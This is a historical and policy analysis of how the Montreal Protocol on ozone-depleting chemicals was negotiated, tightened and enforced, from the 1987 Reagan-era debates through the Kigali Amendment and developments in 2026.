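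The administration also lobbied foreign governments. American ambassadors and senior officials argued for controls in other capitals, and the US Information Agency, the government's overseas publicity service, promoted the American position. Negroponte (1987), in *Ozone Negotiations Letter to Attorney General Meese*, gave the State Department, the agency and Thomas most of the credit for changing other governments' minds. He had an obvious interest in praising his own department. But by June, also according to the State Department, West German and Japanese officials were asking whether the United States had weakened its position, and said that earlier American diplomatic approaches had led them to rethink theirs.

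The campaign seems to have reached officials more than the European public. Grundmann counts eight articles on the subject in *The New York Times* before Montreal, but only two reports in the German press. The numbers are small, and Germans could also have heard about ozone from other sources. Still, West Germany moved towards controls with very little press coverage, which is more consistent with experts persuading officials than with public pressure.

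### Hodel's group against the State Department

The strongest late challenge to the American position came from inside the administration. The National Security Archive (2024), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, traces it to early 1987. That February Paul Gigot, a *Wall Street Journal* editorial writer on a White House fellowship, asked whether the administration had ever decided that the science justified a phase-down. He preferred a freeze. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led the opposition, which included officials from the Commerce Department, the budget office and the White House science office.

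The dispute went to the Domestic Policy Council, a cabinet committee under Attorney General Edwin Meese. Hodel's side doubted the skin cancer forecasts, which extended to 2165 and did not account for better medicine or changes in behaviour. It also thought the Europeans and Japanese should match the American spray-can ban before anyone scheduled further cuts. Negroponte replied that the United States had proposed this four years earlier and other governments had rejected it because Americans still used more CFCs per person than Europeans did.

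Hodel's allies also asked what would happen if large producers stayed outside the treaty or developing countries fully used their exemptions. A working-group paper in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library estimated that the concessions then under discussion could double the ceiling on world production. Benedick saw these questions as part of an effort to prevent agreement, but they were reasonable, and negotiators answered some of them in the final treaty.

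The council met on 20 May and failed to agree. On 1 June Secretary of State George Shultz wrote to Meese that some agencies were trying to reopen the whole negotiation. He warned that a retreat would embarrass the United States abroad and risk the worst outcome for American industry, controls that applied only at home. Shultz offered to take the matter to the president. Meese replied that the council could speed up its review without holding up the talks (Office of the Attorney General, 1987).

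The National Security Archive suspects that Meese quietly supported Hodel, but the positions of his Justice Department make that doubtful. The Domestic Policy Council set out ten issues for Reagan in June and recorded which agencies supported each option. The State and Interior Departments disagreed on four of the ten issues.

| Issue | State Department and EPA | Interior Department | Justice Department |
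|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | When the US delegation judges that enough producing and consuming countries have joined | When enough producing countries have joined, under a fixed formula | Agreed with Interior |
| Credit for the 1978 spray-can ban | No | Yes | Agreed with State |
| 20 per cent cut | Automatic unless two-thirds vote against it | Only if a majority votes for it | Agreed with State |
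| Further 30 per cent cut | Automatic unless two-thirds vote against it | Not to be scheduled yet | Only if a majority votes for it |

The dispute was mainly about the last row. Shultz told Meese that American industry could probably manage the 20 per cent cut with existing products and processes. The further 30 per cent would require new substitutes. Thomas wanted that further cut fixed in advance because companies would not invest in expensive replacements if they expected a later vote to release them from it. A panel of chemists, engineers and toxicologists that EPA convened had likewise concluded that spring that only worldwide regulation would make the new chemicals worth selling.

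### The economists' estimate

The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president and had been sceptical of regulation, became an unexpected ally of the treaty's supporters. In its talking points for a meeting with Reagan, *Domestic Policy Council with the President* (1987), it complained that environmentalists had too often been like "the boy who cried 'wolf'". But its own calculations had led it to support a strong treaty.

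On 15 May, Thomas Moore, a member of the council, set out the figures in *Ozone Background Paper* (Moore, 1987). He took EPA's estimates of how many Americans alive at the time or born by 2075 would avoid dying of skin cancer, and put a monetary value on those lives.

| Step | US deaths avoided | Value of the benefit | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze and 20 per cent cut | 992,900 | About $1.3 trillion | 93 per cent |
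| Further 30 per cent cut | 78,700 | $106 billion | 7 per cent |

Moore estimated that the freeze and the 20 per cent cut would cost no more than $13 billion, with a benefit-cost ratio of about 100 to 1. The further cut also appeared worthwhile to him, though at a much lower ratio, and he noted that governments would review the evidence before it took effect.

Most of the benefit probably came from the freeze alone. Another draft in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, prepared for a different EPA witness, estimated that a worldwide freeze would prevent 1.8 million American deaths and that a 50 per cent reduction would prevent 1.9 million. The estimate for the freeze was so high because EPA compared it with a future in which CFC use grew by 2.5 per cent a year, doubling about every 28 years. A freeze would prevent all of that growth, while a later cut would remove only part of the 1986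 level. The draft's totals were almost twice Moore's, although both drew on EPA's risk assessment, which suggests that the results depended heavily on the assumptions.

Several of those assumptions were open to question. The estimate relied on the ozone models and on a chain of medical effects in which each 1 per cent loss of ozone would raise deaths from melanoma, the most dangerous skin cancer, by 0.8 to 1.5 per cent. It also assumed that other greenhouse gases would keep rising and partly offset the damage, that people would spend as much time in the sun as before, and that they would not benefit from better cancer treatment. The economists replied that staying out of the sun would also be a loss, because people place a high value on being outdoors.

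Other choices made the estimate too low, so the 7 per cent share understates what the second cut might achieve. Moore left out cataracts, non-fatal cancers, and damage to crops and fisheries. He also left out the effect that mattered most to Thomas, that a firm second cut would encourage companies to develop substitutes.

The conclusion about the first step would have held even if the estimates had contained large errors. If the benefits had been ten times smaller and the costs twice as high, the benefits would still have been five times the costs. It was harder to decide how much weight to give future generations. Economists usually discount future benefits, and at a rate of 4 per cent a year, a benefit a century away counts for only about a fiftieth of the same benefit today. Moore's figures work out at about $1.3 million for each death avoided, even though many of those deaths lay several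 generations ahead. Stephen DeCanio, who was on the council's staff at the time, explains in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (2003) that officials recognised this as an ethical question. Once they decided to treat generations equally, any reasonable comparison overwhelmingly favoured regulation.

### Reagan's decision

Reagan met the Domestic Policy Council on 18 June and wrote in his diary that day, "Right now I don't have the answers." That evening John Whitehead, Shultz's deputy, sent the White House chief of staff a short summary of the State Department's position. Reagan initialled the State Department's choice on all four disputed issues in the options paper, which a stamp shows he had seen by 24 June. The White House (1987) issued his instructions the next day. They called for a freeze on CFCs and halons, followed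 by CFC cuts of 20 and then 30 per cent that would go ahead unless two-thirds of the parties voted against them.

Reagan went further on the 30 per cent cut than most of his cabinet wanted. Only EPA and the State Department supported making the cut automatic. Six other agencies, including the Defense and Energy Departments, wanted to require a majority vote in favour, while Interior, Commerce and the science office did not want to schedule the cut at all.

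The economists' estimate cannot fully explain that choice. It strongly supported the freeze and the first cut, which most agencies already accepted, but it supported the second cut less strongly and did not address the voting rule. Benedick gives Shultz much of the credit. He also thinks it helped that Congress, scientists and the press mocked opponents of controls for suggesting that people could protect themselves with cowboy hats and sunglasses. The National Security Archive adds that conservatives in the administration were politically weak that month because of the Iran-Contra hearings, which concerned secret arms sales to Iran. Some writers also point to Reagan's skin cancers, which surgeons removed in 1985 and 1987.

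None of these explanations has direct evidence from Reagan himself. The best-documented reason, which Shultz and the options paper both gave, is that without a treaty the United States would probably have to regulate alone. The White House chose not to publicise the decision, so Reagan does not seem to have made it to win public approval.

### The agreement in Montreal

In July Whitehead reported that Canada, Norway and New Zealand openly supported the American position and that Belgium and Denmark supported it privately. But the European Commission's stance was encouraging Japan and the Soviet Union to resist large cuts.

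Delegates also disagreed about what the percentages should apply to. The Community wanted to limit production alone, while the United States wanted to limit consumption, which it defined as production plus imports minus exports. Reinstein recalls that the Community exported about 40 per cent of its output. If it made 100 tonnes and exported 40, halving production would leave 50 tonnes. The Community could keep all of it, so its own use would fall by only a sixth, from 60 tonnes to 50, while its foreign customers would get nothing.

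Over dinner, Reinstein and a friend at the European Commission worked out a compromise that would limit both. Neither of them had permission to propose it, so they asked a Swedish delegate to do so. The Community agreed fairly easily, but EPA objected, and Reinstein pushed it through only during the final session in September.

The Protocol that governments signed on 16 September 1987 covers five CFCs and three halons. It sets the following limits for industrialised countries, relative to 1986 levels.

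| Start date | Limit |
|---|---|
| 1 July 1989 | CFCs frozen at the 1986 level |
| 1 January 1992 | Halons frozen at the 1986 level |
| 1 July 1993 | CFCs 20 per cent below the 1986 level |
| 1 July 1998 | CFCs 50 per cent below the 1986 level, unless the parties vote against the cut |

The last cut would take effect unless a two-thirds majority of the parties voting, accounting for at least two-thirds of the members' consumption, chose to stop it. The negotiators had adopted the automatic version of the cut, along with the weighted voting that the whole American cabinet wanted.

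The treaty limits the CFCs as a group and weights each one by how much ozone it destroys. A tonne of CFC-12 counts the same as a tonne of CFC-11, while a tonne of CFC-113 counts as 0.8 tonnes of CFC-11. A country can therefore give up the easiest uses first and keep more of a chemical that is hard to replace. This mattered to the American military, which had no substitute for CFC-113 in some equipment. The halons are a separate group, which the treaty froze but did not cut.

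The protocol allowed production to exceed the limit by 10 per cent of the 1986 level, or 15 per cent from 1998, to supply developing countries or to concentrate output in fewer factories. It also met the needs of particular governments. The Community's members could meet their consumption limits jointly, and the Soviet Union could count some factories already under construction towards its 1986 level.

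Developing countries may delay the controls for ten years as long as they use less than 0.3 kilograms per person. Americans used about 0.9 kilograms each in 1985. Few developing countries had taken much part in the talks. Reinstein says the Americans had tried hard to bring in South Korea, which was industrialising quickly, but its negotiators did not come.

The trade restrictions were meant to stop countries from profiting by staying out of the treaty. Within a year of the treaty's entry into force, members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from countries outside it. Within three years they had to list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and members that did not object to the list then had to ban those imports too. Within five years they had to decide whether it would be feasible to ban goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as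 electronics. From 1993 industrialised members could no longer subtract exports to non-members when calculating their own consumption, so those sales counted against their allowance. A non-member could avoid the restrictions on its trade by showing that it followed the same controls.

These rules made staying out of the treaty more expensive each time another large economy joined. With the cuts alone, a country outside the treaty could have kept making cheap refrigerators with CFCs and sold them to members whose own manufacturers had to pay for substitutes.

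The Protocol was to take effect on 1 January 1989 if, by then, at least eleven parties that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986 had ratified it. This requirement met one of Hodel's concerns, because a few small countries could not bring the treaty into force by themselves. The State Department told Reagan that the threshold could not be met without the United States.

From 1990 the parties must review the controls at least every four years, using reports from expert panels on science, the environment, technology and economics. They can tighten the limits on listed chemicals by adjustment. They must try to reach consensus first, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of the parties' total consumption can decide. The new limits normally bind every party, including those that voted against them, six months after formal notice, without ratification.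 Adding a chemical is harder because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

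## How expert panels turned a 50 per cent cut into a phase-out

Before the first review of the Montreal limits, due in 1990, the United States, the European Community and the largest producer had concluded that halving CFCs was not enough. They began to change position on 15 March 1988, when a scientific panel led by Robert Watson of NASA announced that ozone had declined over the northern mid-latitudes, where most people in industrialised countries live.

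### The Ozone Trends Panel

NASA had set up the Ozone Trends Panel in October 1986 with NOAA, the Federal Aviation Administration, WMO and UNEP. More than 100 scientists took part in checking two claims from 1985. The first was that there was an ozone hole over Antarctica. The second was that ozone was falling by about 1 per cent a year worldwide, as satellite readings seemed to show. Ground stations showed a smaller decline.

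This panel reanalysed nearly all of the measurements, whereas most assessments review published papers. Neil Harris, a doctoral student under Sherwood Rowland, did most of the work on the ground stations. He explained in an interview (Brysse 2009, *Neil Harris*) that earlier studies had averaged the whole year and given less weight to the winter months, when ozone varies most. That method would hide much of any loss concentrated in winter.

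Harris began with the station at Arosa in Switzerland, whose record goes back to 1926. He compared each month's average before and after 1970 and found a seasonal pattern in the differences. He then copied figures by hand from printed volumes for Bismarck, North Dakota, and Edmonton, Canada, and found much the same pattern. Another member of the panel, Rumen Bojkov, was meanwhile cleaning up the station records, which made it easier to tell a real trend from a change in the instruments.

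The check showed that the satellite result was unreliable. The instruments on Nimbus 7 relied on a diffuser plate, which reflects sunlight into the sensor for comparison with light from the Earth, and the plate degrades in space. At the panel's meetings, Walter Komhyr of NOAA described in detail how he had kept the standard ground instrument calibrated since the 1960s, and nobody could find a fault. Harris recalled that this worried the NASA team enough to re-examine their own instrument, and they found that the plate had been unstable.

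The panel rescaled the satellite data to match the ground stations. The corrected ozone loss between October 1978 and October 1985 was only 2 to 3 per cent, and declining solar activity could account for 0.7 to 2 percentage points of it.

The more important result came from the ground stations. After allowing for the solar cycle and a regular shift in tropical winds, the panel found that ozone between 30° and 64° north had fallen by 1.7 to 3.0 per cent from 1969 to 1986. In winter the loss was 2.3 to 6.2 per cent, whereas most models had predicted 0.8 to 2.0 per cent.

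The panel was more confident about the cause of the ozone loss in Antarctica than in the north. It wrote that the weight of evidence "strongly indicates" that man-made chlorine was primarily responsible for the Antarctic loss, while the northern losses "may be" due "wholly, or in part" to trace gases, mainly CFCs. The assessment two years earlier had found no statistically significant loss at middle latitudes. Although the cause was less certain there, the new northern figures gave negotiators an answer to opponents who said the harm existed only in models or over uninhabited Antarctica.

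### DuPont's reversal

In February 1988 three American senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on 4 March, though he said the company stood by its 1975 promise, according to Greenpeace's *Du Pont*. The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously that month. On 24 March, nine days after the panel's announcement, DuPont said that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

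DuPont's atmospheric scientist, Mac McFarland, had been the only industry member of the panel. Maxwell and Briscoe recount that he and Joe Steed recommended the withdrawal as soon as the findings were public, arguing that the stratosphere would not recover unless CFC production almost ended. A DuPont manager later testified that nobody discussed the financial effect that week.

Maxwell and Briscoe doubt that science was the whole reason. DuPont had been moving towards substitutes since 1986, and its managers knew that the findings would bring stricter rules. One vice-president argued that if DuPont waited, other producers would announce first and take the credit. The timing still suggests that the findings mattered, since Heckert had refused the same request so recently. The main change in those three weeks was probably that the data became public, since DuPont's own scientist had already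 helped to review it.

DuPont gave no timetable for its promise, as the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* noted in April, but its customers now knew that supplies would end. That month, 15 makers of foam food containers pledged to give up the most harmful CFCs by the end of the year. In September Lee Thomas, the head of EPA, cited the panel when he said for the first time that countries must go beyond the Protocol (the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988)).

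### Why halving emissions was not enough

A simple calculation shows why the 1987 terms could not stop chlorine from building up. Treat the atmosphere as a single box. Each year factories and leaking equipment add some gas to it, and sunlight destroys a fixed fraction of whatever is there:

yearly change in stock = emissions − (stock ÷ lifetime)

Suppose a gas lasts 100 years, the atmosphere already holds 8 million tonnes of it, and the world releases 400,000 tonnes a year. These round numbers are close to those for CFC-12 in the mid-1980s. Sunlight removes a hundredth of the stock each year, or 80,000 tonnes, so the stock grows by 320,000 tonnes. If governments halved emissions overnight, the world would still release 200,000 tonnes a year, and the stock would keep growing by 120,000 tonnes a year.

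The stock after *t* years is *Eτ* + (*S₀* − *Eτ*)e^(−*t*/*τ*), where *E* is emissions, *τ* is lifetime and *S₀* is the starting stock. This formula gives the following results.

| Yearly emissions (thousand tonnes) | Change in the first year | Stock after 50 years | Stock after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (no cut) | +320 | 20,600 | 28,200 |
| 200 (50 per cent cut) | +120 | 12,700 | 15,600 |
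| 80 (80 per cent cut) | 0 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 60 (85 per cent cut) | −20 | 7,200 | 6,700 |
| 0 | −80 | 4,900 | 2,900 |

If emissions were halved, the atmosphere would still hold almost 60 per cent more of the gas after fifty years than when the cut began. Only a cut of at least 80 per cent would stop the rise, which is why EPA officials spoke in 1986 of an immediate cut of 85 per cent. The treaty was weaker than the example, because developing countries could increase their use for ten years and old equipment kept leaking.

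NOAA's *Are there controls on the production of ozone-depleting substances?* reaches the same conclusion with more detailed projections, which combine chlorine and bromine into one measure of how much ozone they can destroy. Under the 1987 terms, that measure would have kept rising, though more slowly than without a treaty. The 1990 revision would only have slowed the rise further. The terms agreed in 1992 were the first projected to produce a lasting decline.

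### How the technology panel works

Chemists could calculate how deep the cuts had to be, but not whether refrigerator makers or hospitals could adapt to them. At their first meeting, in Helsinki in May 1989, the parties endorsed four panels, on science, environmental effects, technology and economics. The technology and economics panels merged after 1990 into the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP).

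TEAP has a small central group and several technical committees, each responsible for a set of uses such as foams, refrigeration or fire protection. Governments nominate the members, but members do not represent their countries or employers. Many are engineers from companies that use the chemicals. Others come from chemical producers, universities, government agencies and consultancies. Industry members' employers usually pay for their time.

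A committee divides its field into separate applications, because a general question such as whether industry can do without CFC-113 has no useful answer. For each application, members ask what property of the chemical the job requires, which alternatives are on sale or in development, and how these compare in performance, safety and cost. Engineers who have tried an alternative in their own factories report what happened. The committee then estimates how far companies could replace the chemical and by when, and the parties decide what to do with the estimate.

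This arrangement made it hard for companies to exaggerate. A company could tell a minister that no substitute existed, and the minister had little means of checking, but that claim was harder to make to a committee that included a competitor who had already switched to one.

From 1992 governments also had to apply for permission to keep making a chemical after its phase-out date. The parties count a use as essential only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and has no feasible and acceptable alternative. TEAP examines each application. When governments applied to keep producing halons for fire-fighting in 1994, it advised that recycled stocks could meet the need, and the parties allowed no new production. TEAP did accept some claims, and makers of asthma inhalers received exemptions for CFCs for many years because reformulated medicines had to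 pass clinical trials before patients could use them.

The method worked best in electronics. Soldering leaves circuit boards with a sticky residue called flux, which can corrode the metal or cause faults. Manufacturers and the American military had insisted on CFC-113 because it dissolved the flux, dried quickly and did not damage plastic parts.

But manufacturers only needed a reliable board, and there were other ways to produce one. In 1988 a working group of electronics companies, EPA and the US Defense Department devised a test that measured how clean CFC-113 left a board and used that result as the standard for other cleaners. Some water-based cleaners passed, as did the natural solvent that AT&T and Petroferm had announced. Some companies stopped cleaning altogether and used a flux that left very little residue. Engineers from companies making these changes, such as AT&T and Nortel,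 sat on the solvents committee and could describe the costs and failures at first hand.

Chemical producers had expected to sell a replacement. DuPont tested a promising one, but the Los Angeles Times reported in March 1988 that it was highly toxic to laboratory animals. Electronics companies did not wait for another. "We figured we would be better off moving at our own pace," one environmental manager told Maxwell and Briscoe, who note that DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business because of the switch.

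One objection to TEAP is that its members have a stake in its advice. An engineer has reason to call HCFCs essential if their employer sells them, or to call a new process ready if their employer has patented it. Defenders reply that outsiders lack the necessary knowledge, that members must declare their interests, and that employees of companies with opposing interests sit on the same committee and check each other.

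That reply works well for solvents, where users had little to lose by abandoning their suppliers. It is weaker, and Falkner's argument about corporate influence is stronger, where users and producers wanted the same thing, as refrigerator makers and chemical companies often did. Any bias in the panel's judgements seems to have been towards caution. It had thought a 95 per cent cut feasible by 2000, but industrialised countries ended almost all CFC production by 1996.

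### London and Copenhagen

By the time the parties met in London in June 1990, the evidence of ozone depletion had grown stronger. The Ozone Secretariat, which serves the treaty, had circulated findings that winter ozone over the northern mid-latitudes fell by 3 to 5.5 per cent between 1969 and 1988, a loss that known natural processes could not explain. Scientists had also found in the Arctic the same chemical conditions that destroy ozone over Antarctica. Political support for a phase-out had also grown, with the European Community's environment ministers agreeing in March 1989 to eliminate CFCs by the end of the century.

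The parties agreed in London to phase out CFCs and halons by 2000 in industrialised countries and by 2010 in developing ones. The stricter limits on chemicals already on the list, passed as an adjustment, took effect in March 1991. The amendment that added new chemicals, including the solvents carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, needed ratification and did not come into force until August 1992. The parties can outvote a minority on an adjustment, but they have passed every one by consensus. The possibility of a vote may have made it less attractive to hold out.

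Developing countries had been the main obstacle. They argued that industrialised countries used more than 80 per cent of the world's CFCs and had caused the problem. China and India had not joined the Protocol, and their consumption was growing fast enough to undo much of its benefit. The parties therefore created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrialised countries pay developing countries' extra costs of compliance, such as converting a refrigerator factory, but not the cost of a factory the country would have built anyway. Seven developing and seven industrialised countries govern the Fund, and a decision needs a majority in each group. The first three-year budget was to rise from $160 million to $240 million if China and India joined the Protocol, and both had joined by 1992. Industrialised countries promised to help with access to technology but refused to make companies license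 it.

The next tightening came two years later. A 1991 assessment found that ozone was declining outside the tropics in every season, including the months when people spend the most time in the sun. That October, DuPont cited the findings and brought forward the end of its CFC production to 1996 (*Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out*, Los Angeles Times, 1991). According to Maxwell and Briscoe, its executives urged EPA to move faster, and President George H. W. Bush then set the end of 1995 as the American deadline.

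By 1991, scientists could tell governments what each phase-out date would achieve. NOAA's *Future Cl-Br Loading and Ozone Depletion*, a chapter of that year's assessment, compared the chlorine levels that different schedules would produce. It projected that chlorine would peak at about 4.1 parts per billion in the late 1990s and found that a faster phase-out would lower that peak.

In Copenhagen in November 1992, the parties brought forward the deadlines for ending production in industrialised countries, to the start of 1996 for CFCs and the start of 1994 for halons. They also set the first binding limits on HCFCs, which they had left uncontrolled in London. In 2007 they adjusted the protocol again, bringing the HCFC phase-out forward by about ten years. Nearly all HCFC production ended by 2020 in industrialised countries and must end by 2030 in developing ones.

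Experts clearly shaped these decisions, since each followed a new assessment and used its results. But public concern about the environment was also intense from 1988 to 1992, so London and Copenhagen cannot show whether the panels would have succeeded without it.

### HFCs and the Kigali Amendment

Two later episodes are a better test, because they came when ozone had largely left the news. The first concerned HFCs, the substitutes that do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-134a warms the climate about 1,470 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide, according to NOAA.

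In 2009 researchers projected that by 2050 HFC emissions could have 9 to 19 per cent of the warming effect of carbon dioxide emissions. Two island states, Micronesia and Mauritius, proposed an amendment to phase HFCs down that year, and the United States, Canada and Mexico soon followed with their own. TEAP then reported repeatedly on what could replace HFCs in each use. Yet the parties did not open formal negotiations on the proposals until late 2015. India, China and the Gulf states argued for years that HFCs belonged under the UN climate convention, and countries with very hot summers doubted that the alternatives would work in the heat.

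The parties adopted the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016. Industrialised countries must cut HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036, most developing countries by 80 per cent by 2045, and a group that includes India by 85 per cent by 2047. WMO reported in 2025 that 164 parties had ratified the amendment. The 2022 assessment estimated that it would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

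No frightening discovery about HFCs preceded the Kigali Amendment, and few members of the public knew what they were, so to that extent experts and officials did extend the treaty without alarm. But diplomacy and industry helped them. The American and Chinese presidents had agreed in 2013 to work together on HFCs, and the 2015 Paris climate agreement had raised interest in any measure that would limit warming. Chemical companies also had new products to sell. One of them, HFO-1234yf, breaks down in about 12 days, compared with 14 years for HFC-134a, and has almost no effect on the climate. Even so, agreement took seven years from the first proposals, whereas for CFCs the parties had moved from a 50 per cent cut to a complete phase-out in less than three.

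### The unexpected CFC-11

The second episode tested whether experts could detect cheating. Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2010. Its concentration in the air should have fallen steadily as sunlight destroyed what was already there and old foam released less each year. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012.

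Scientists can also use the one-box equation in reverse, calculating how much of a gas is entering the air from its stock, the yearly change in that stock and the gas's lifetime. Montzka's group found that CFC-11 emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or a quarter, and concluded that somebody was probably making the gas again.

Measurements at stations in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, where emissions had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. There were too few stations elsewhere to locate the rest. Reporters and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, visited or telephoned Chinese foam manufacturers, and several admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted some offenders, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen close to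 their earlier level.

The treaty's scientific panel modelled the consequences in its *Report on the unexpected emissions of CFC-11* (2021). NOAA attributes only a small part of the slower recovery to the episode. If the production had continued for decades, the damage would have been much greater.

Scientists found the violation with no public pressure to look for it, because they were already taking routine measurements. Air samples could show which region the factories were in, but outside investigators had to identify the companies, and the Chinese government had to close them. Christina Theodoridi of the Natural Resources Defense Council, quoted by an industry association in *Ozone Depleting Substances*, argued that without atmospheric monitoring the parties could not check countries' own reports.

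### The ozone layer and the treaty in late 2026

The treaty has phased out 99.5 per cent of the chemicals that damage ozone, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The recovery is harder to see from year to year because weather strongly affects the size of the hole. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026). A strong polar vortex enlarged the 2026 hole, which peaked at 27.1 million square kilometres on 18 September. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the same weather would have produced a hole one to two million square miles (2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres) larger at the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000 (NOAA).

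The rules still allow some damaging emissions. NOAA calculates that if all emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had stopped in 2023, including those from old equipment and from their permitted use as raw materials, chlorine and bromine would return to their 1980 level about ten years sooner than it now expects.

The parties met again in Kigali from 2 to 7 November 2026. They agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029, of which $360 million is new and the rest is unspent from earlier years. To save money, they reorganised one of TEAP's committees, allowed two others to report only every two years, and reduced some in-person meetings. They could not agree on stronger measures against illegal trade.

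The parties also discussed a discrepancy that resembles the CFC-11 case. The atmosphere contains more HFC-23 than countries' reports can explain. HFC-23 is mainly a by-product of making HCFC-22, and it stays in the air for more than two centuries. They asked the scientific panel for further analysis and encouraged governments to share their measurements, but did not require them to.

Such gaps may become harder to find. WMO warned in September 2026 that the world was losing its ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery as the network of monitoring stations shrank (Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026)). In Kigali the parties considered building new stations in regions that have few, mostly in the global South. They acknowledged the need but could not settle the terms for host countries, and the meeting ended without a decision.

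## Which explanation of the Montreal Protocol fits the evidence

Governments considered controls on ozone-depleting chemicals or their substitutes in five main episodes between 1974 and 2016. This table's ratings of public alarm are rough because pollsters and researchers measured public alarm only occasionally.

| Episode | What experts agreed | Public alarm | Substitutes | Controls that followed |
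|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spray cans, 1974–1978 | CFCs reach the stratosphere and would probably reduce ozone; nobody had measured a loss | High in the United States, low in most of Europe | On sale, often cheaper than CFCs | Curbs on sprays in four countries; a loose cap in the European Community |
| Vienna Convention, 1979–1985 | CFCs pose a risk, but forecasts of ozone loss had fallen sharply | Low | On sale for sprays; producers had stopped work on most others | None |
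| Montreal Protocol, 1985–1987 | Growing CFC use would cause serious loss; the cause of the ozone hole was uncertain | Probably rising | On sale for sprays; candidates for most other uses | A freeze, then a halving of CFCs |
| London and Copenhagen, 1988–1992 | CFCs cause the hole, and ozone is also falling further north | High | Arriving quickly | Full phase-out of CFCs |
| Kigali Amendment, 2009–2016 | HFCs warm the climate | Low | On sale for many uses | Phase-down of HFCs |

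The comparison is most useful for ruling out explanations. Expert agreement did not guarantee controls, since the Vienna Convention contained none. Governments acted on HFCs without much public alarm, and they set the first worldwide limits before industry could replace CFCs in every use. Whenever governments agreed to binding limits, companies could already replace some of the chemicals at modest cost. But that was also true before Vienna, so cheap substitutes for some uses were not enough to produce limits.

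Five episodes cannot show which factor mattered most, because there are about as many explanations as cases and each episode changed the conditions for the next. The Vienna resolution set the timetable for Montreal. The limits agreed in Montreal led companies to develop the substitutes that made the London phase-out affordable, so the state of the substitutes was partly a result of earlier controls. Some people, such as Watson and Tolba, also worked on several of the agreements.

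### Experts, advocates and the framing of uncertain science

Haas credits experts with the most influence. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* he argues that an expert community influenced the timing and strictness of CFC controls, partly by persuading individuals and partly by taking over governments' decision-making channels. Winning over the United States and DuPont then changed the situation for other governments and companies.

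The evidence on the strictness of controls supports Haas. American officials who accepted the chlorine theory opened the negotiations by asking for cuts of up to 95 per cent, and West Germany moved towards controls with hardly any press coverage. The timing of American policy is harder for him to explain. The American academy's forecasts of ozone loss were highest in 1979, shortly before EPA gave up its plan for further controls, and close to their lowest when the United States began to press for a treaty.

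The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, describes an abrupt change in the American position. In 1982, members of the American delegation indicated that they would not have banned CFC sprays if they had known in 1977 what they knew in 1982. A year later, the United States supported international controls. Sunstein links the change to William Ruckelshaus's arrival as head of EPA. That explains the change better than the science does, because forecasts of ozone loss were still falling.

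In *Ozone Diplomacy*, Benedick calls science indispensable to the treaty, but stresses that the negotiators relied on theory, without proof of damage, and treated the ozone hole as an anomaly. The American negotiating papers support his account, since the hole is not part of their case for controls. But the papers cannot show how much the hole added to ministers' sense of urgency.

The political scientist Karen Litfin thinks it did so indirectly. In *Ozone Discourses* (1994) she argues that the people who pass scientific findings to governments also choose how to frame them. In the early 1980s the debate was mostly about how much ozone loss the models predicted, and that figure had become small and kept changing. EPA officials preferred to ask how much chlorine was building up in the stratosphere. Scientists could calculate that with more confidence, and the answer implied very deep cuts.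 According to Litfin, the hole helped this precautionary framing prevail because the models had failed to predict such an enormous loss, even though nobody had yet proved what caused the hole.

Litfin can explain why support for controls grew while the forecasts were mild, which Haas cannot easily do. But the United States and Canada were warning of a sudden collapse in ozone before anyone reported the hole, so the discovery probably made an existing argument more persuasive. It is hard to say how much more, because a change of framing leaves little evidence apart from the decisions it is supposed to explain.

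Grundmann credits scientists who campaigned openly. He denies that an expert community in Haas's sense existed before the joint assessments of the 1980s. Many colleagues regarded Sherwood Rowland as an extremist when he called for a ban on CFC sprays. Rowland and a few allies gained credibility as the evidence accumulated, especially after the ozone hole was discovered, and they helped alarm the public. Grundmann accepts that officials used the assessments to justify controls but doubts that the assessments were the main reason for adopting them.

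This fits the 1970s well, when the boycott and the first state laws preceded the academy's report. For 1987, Grundmann relies partly on Winfried Lang, the Austrian diplomat who chaired the negotiations. Lang recalled that the American delegation used the media to raise public expectations and pressure the Europeans. But he left open whether this had changed the European Community's position or its members had reconsidered for their own reasons.

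Britain fits Grundmann's explanation poorly. In early 1987, American environmentalists campaigned there through television interviews and questions in Parliament. The campaign was so successful that in April the British government asked the State Department to restrain them, but Britain still resisted strong controls until after Montreal. Public concern explains the American spray-can ban, and probably the speed of the phase-out after 1988, better than it explains the 1987 treaty.

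### What each country stood to gain

Sunstein's own explanation is national interest. He argues that the United States supported the Montreal Protocol and rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, mainly because of what Americans expected to gain and pay. His ozone figures are EPA estimates taken from the economist Scott Barrett, and he relies on the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer for Kyoto.

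| Expected effect on the United States, in billions of dollars | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal limits, United States acting alone | 1,373 | 21 | +1,352 |
| Montreal limits, all parties | 3,575 | 21 | +3,554 |
| Kyoto limits, United States acting alone | About 0 | 325 | −325 |
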